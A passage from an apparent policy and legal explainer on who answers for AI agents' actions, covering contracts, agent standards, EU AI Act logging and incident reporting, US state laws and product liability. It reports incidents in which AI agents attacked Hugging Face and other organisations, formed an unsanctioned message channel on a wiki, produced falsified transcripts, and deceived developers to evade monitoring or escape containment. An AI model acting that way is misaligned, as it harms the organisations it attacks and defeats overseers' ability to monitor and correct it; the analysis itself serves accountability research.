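The manufacturer whose crates are waiting at the Swiss border will want to know who must explain the wrong weight and who pays for the delay. Its contract is with the logistics company, which has a separate contract with the customs vendor, so the manufacturer can normally claim only from the logistics company. The logistics company can then try to recover the money from the vendor. Customs authorities usually hold whoever lodges a declaration responsible for its figures, even if software filled them in, so the companies should also agree on whose name the customs agent files under.

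If the contracts don't mention records, the logistics company may delete its agent's message before anyone asks for it. Standards and laws could cover record-keeping where contracts don't, but standards are mostly voluntary, and the new AI laws place their incident-reporting duties mainly on model developers, none of which was a party to the shipment.

### What the standards bodies can require

The Agentic AI Foundation hosts A2A and MCP, and the people who run those projects decide what the specifications require. They could turn A2A's recommendation to forward trace labels into a requirement. A logistics company that dropped the label could then not claim to conform to A2A. However, the foundation can't inspect the company's logs or fine it, so the requirement would have legal force only if a contract or law referred to it.

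The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members in October, less than a year after its launch. Recent additions include Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada, the Gates Foundation and Mozilla. The foundation's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, says members are asking who is accountable when an agent acts on their behalf. A standard can help answer this by preserving evidence, such as a signed message, but contracts and courts determine who pays for any harm.

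NIST, the US standards agency, joined as an associate member in the same quarter. In February 2026 it had launched its own AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers agents' security, identity and interoperability. In a related concept paper, NIST asks how companies can apply existing login standards to agents, and how an agent can prove that somebody delegated authority to it. With a good answer, companies could pass the clerk's 500-euro limit along as far as the customs vendor. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, although a customer can make following it a condition of a contract.

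The shipment also relies on standards from two older bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised OAuth, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised the trace label. Both host early proposals for agent protocols, but these have little formal standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless somebody renews it. A W3C community group can publish a report without the consortium adopting it as a standard.

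Governments and AI companies have made broader promises. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Neither agreement gives the manufacturer a right to see the logistics company's messages.

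### Logs and human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties on logging and human oversight cover only *high-risk* systems, such as systems for selecting job applicants. Booking freight and declaring the weight of pump parts are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these rules do not require any of the three companies to keep a log of the shipment.

Suppose instead that the logistics company uses another firm's agent to rank applicants for driving jobs. The provider must design the agent to record events automatically and to let people oversee and stop it. The logistics company must assign competent people to that oversight and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the agent passes some of the work to a third company, the logistics company may not control the log needed to explain a bad decision.

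Article 73 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission published draft guidance on this duty, which it originally said would start in August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules to December 2027.

### Incidents that model developers must report

A separate part of the Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their developers to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

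DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, explains that an incident counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A delay to forty crates almost certainly doesn't meet this definition.

Suppose instead that a pump still contained hazardous fluid, the logistics agent left this out of its message, and the fluid badly burned a warehouse worker. The developer of the agent's model might then have to file a report under Article 55, but it may never hear about the accident. The logistics company would know, but Article 55 places no duty on it unless it also develops such a model.

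In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed laws of their own. The deadlines below come from Fischer and Presta, except for the EU's figures in days, which come from Nolan:

| Jurisdiction | Deadline for a report | When the duty applies |
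|---|---|---|
| EU | Without undue delay; 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The EU's reporting deadlines in days come from the code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, although Nolan attributes them to Article 55. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies have a duty to report whether or not they sign.

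The American state laws set short reporting deadlines but define reportable incidents narrowly. Under California's law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no known escape by an AI agent has clearly met this definition, and they find no federal law that clearly requires a report.

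How soon a company reports an incident also depends on how soon it detects it. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack a day after finding evidence of it, well within 72 hours. But it found that evidence nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay.

### Whether the rules reach a model inside a laboratory

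About 95% of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that Article 55 applies only once a developer places a model on the market, which would exclude most of those agents. The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

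Both readings have some support. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as placing something on the market. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it meant to run a closed test and that its agents reached real systems by accident. The Commission's position is easier to defend for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

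Lawyers also disagree about whether the attack was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes it, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

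Agents' messages fit the reporting rules even less well. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either. An operator could therefore discover an unsanctioned channel with a thousand members and have no clear duty to report it until a security breach or serious harm occurs.

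### The European Commission's inquiry

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company did not report another episode from May, in which its agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says the agents performed harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest.

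Nolan wrote on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about the German wiki incident, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it is later and distinguishes between the three incidents. The earlier confirmation may have referred to the Hugging Face report.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in October the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient. In a wider round of questions, the Commission asked developers, among other things, whether their models run in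 environments that the models cannot escape.

By 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Proceedings could begin that month or slip to January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Proceedings could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that staff were assessing the replies.

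The AI Office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its recall, but these powers have little effect on a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down one model and moved to another. OpenAI had shut down the research model. Pandit suggests that regulators instead specify safeguards for the future, such as keeping models offline until the developer fixes a problem.

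Staffing may limit what the office can do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began. Even METR's inquiry, which covered one week at one company, took three people and a great deal of computing.

### Who answers for harm

American computer-crime law is poorly suited to attacks that no person intended. Fischer and Presta explain that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access without permission, and they conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack others. Their conclusion seems too broad, because a victim can sue for negligence without proving intent, though the victim would still have to show that the company took too little care.

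*Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company faces growing legal risks after alerting more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had earlier told it to preserve its documents. A demand to preserve documents can create a duty to keep records where no AI law does, but it usually comes only after something has gone wrong, and it could not recover the messages that OpenAI had already erased from its package store.

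The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people but not companies, so the burned warehouse worker could claim under it, but the manufacturer could not use it to recover the cost of the delay. If defects in both the logistics agent and the customs agent caused the injury, the worker could claim the full amount from either maker. If the claim is plausible, the worker could also ask a court to order the makers to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the message that omitted the fluid.

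A maker can defend itself by showing that it lost control of a product against its will. Gori asks whether a developer whose agent escapes could use this defence simply by saying it didn't want the escape, or whether a court should examine what the developer did to prevent it. If courts accepted that statement alone, developers with weak containment would benefit most.

### The dispute over disclosure

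Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to say nothing about the German wiki. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, according to Nolan. That denial doesn't address whether executives had.

OpenAI also argued that the wiki resembled behaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. The industry does largely lack a standard, as the gaps in the law show, but a company can disclose an incident without one. If OpenAI knew about the wiki by 2 July, when the last edits appeared, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 17 July, seven weeks before outsiders published their report.

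Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. He promised hearings if the Democrats won the House of Representatives in November, which they did.

OpenAI published its promised rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework describes which cases the company will disclose and what each report will contain. It is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it or decide that a case falls outside it.

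Critics want disclosure to be mandatory. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the report on the wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have disclosed the incident immediately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that AI companies should not be the ones to decide whether such events become public. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, wants to expand existing American laws to cover such events.

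A company has some reason to wait before reporting an incident, since early findings can be wrong or incomplete, as METR's were. A preliminary report followed by a fuller one would deal with this fairly well. OpenAI came to a similar view after its agents broke into an Australian government site with Medicare statistics. It took a month to notify the government, then apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. Companies may also fear that a report will count against them, but according to act legal, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

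Critics also dispute the independence of the outside investigation. OpenAI chose the investigators and limited their work mainly to the week from 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's own report omits the instructions the company gave the agents. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms of the investigation made a truly independent inquiry impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that groups such as METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. Even so, METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts.

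Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish traces showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did. In the shipment case, publication would also expose hauliers' rates and customers' addresses. Requiring companies to give the traces to a regulator or a court in confidence would avoid most of that harm. The requirement would have to cover the logistics company and the customs vendor as well as the model developers, because those two companies hold the records that explain the wrong weight.
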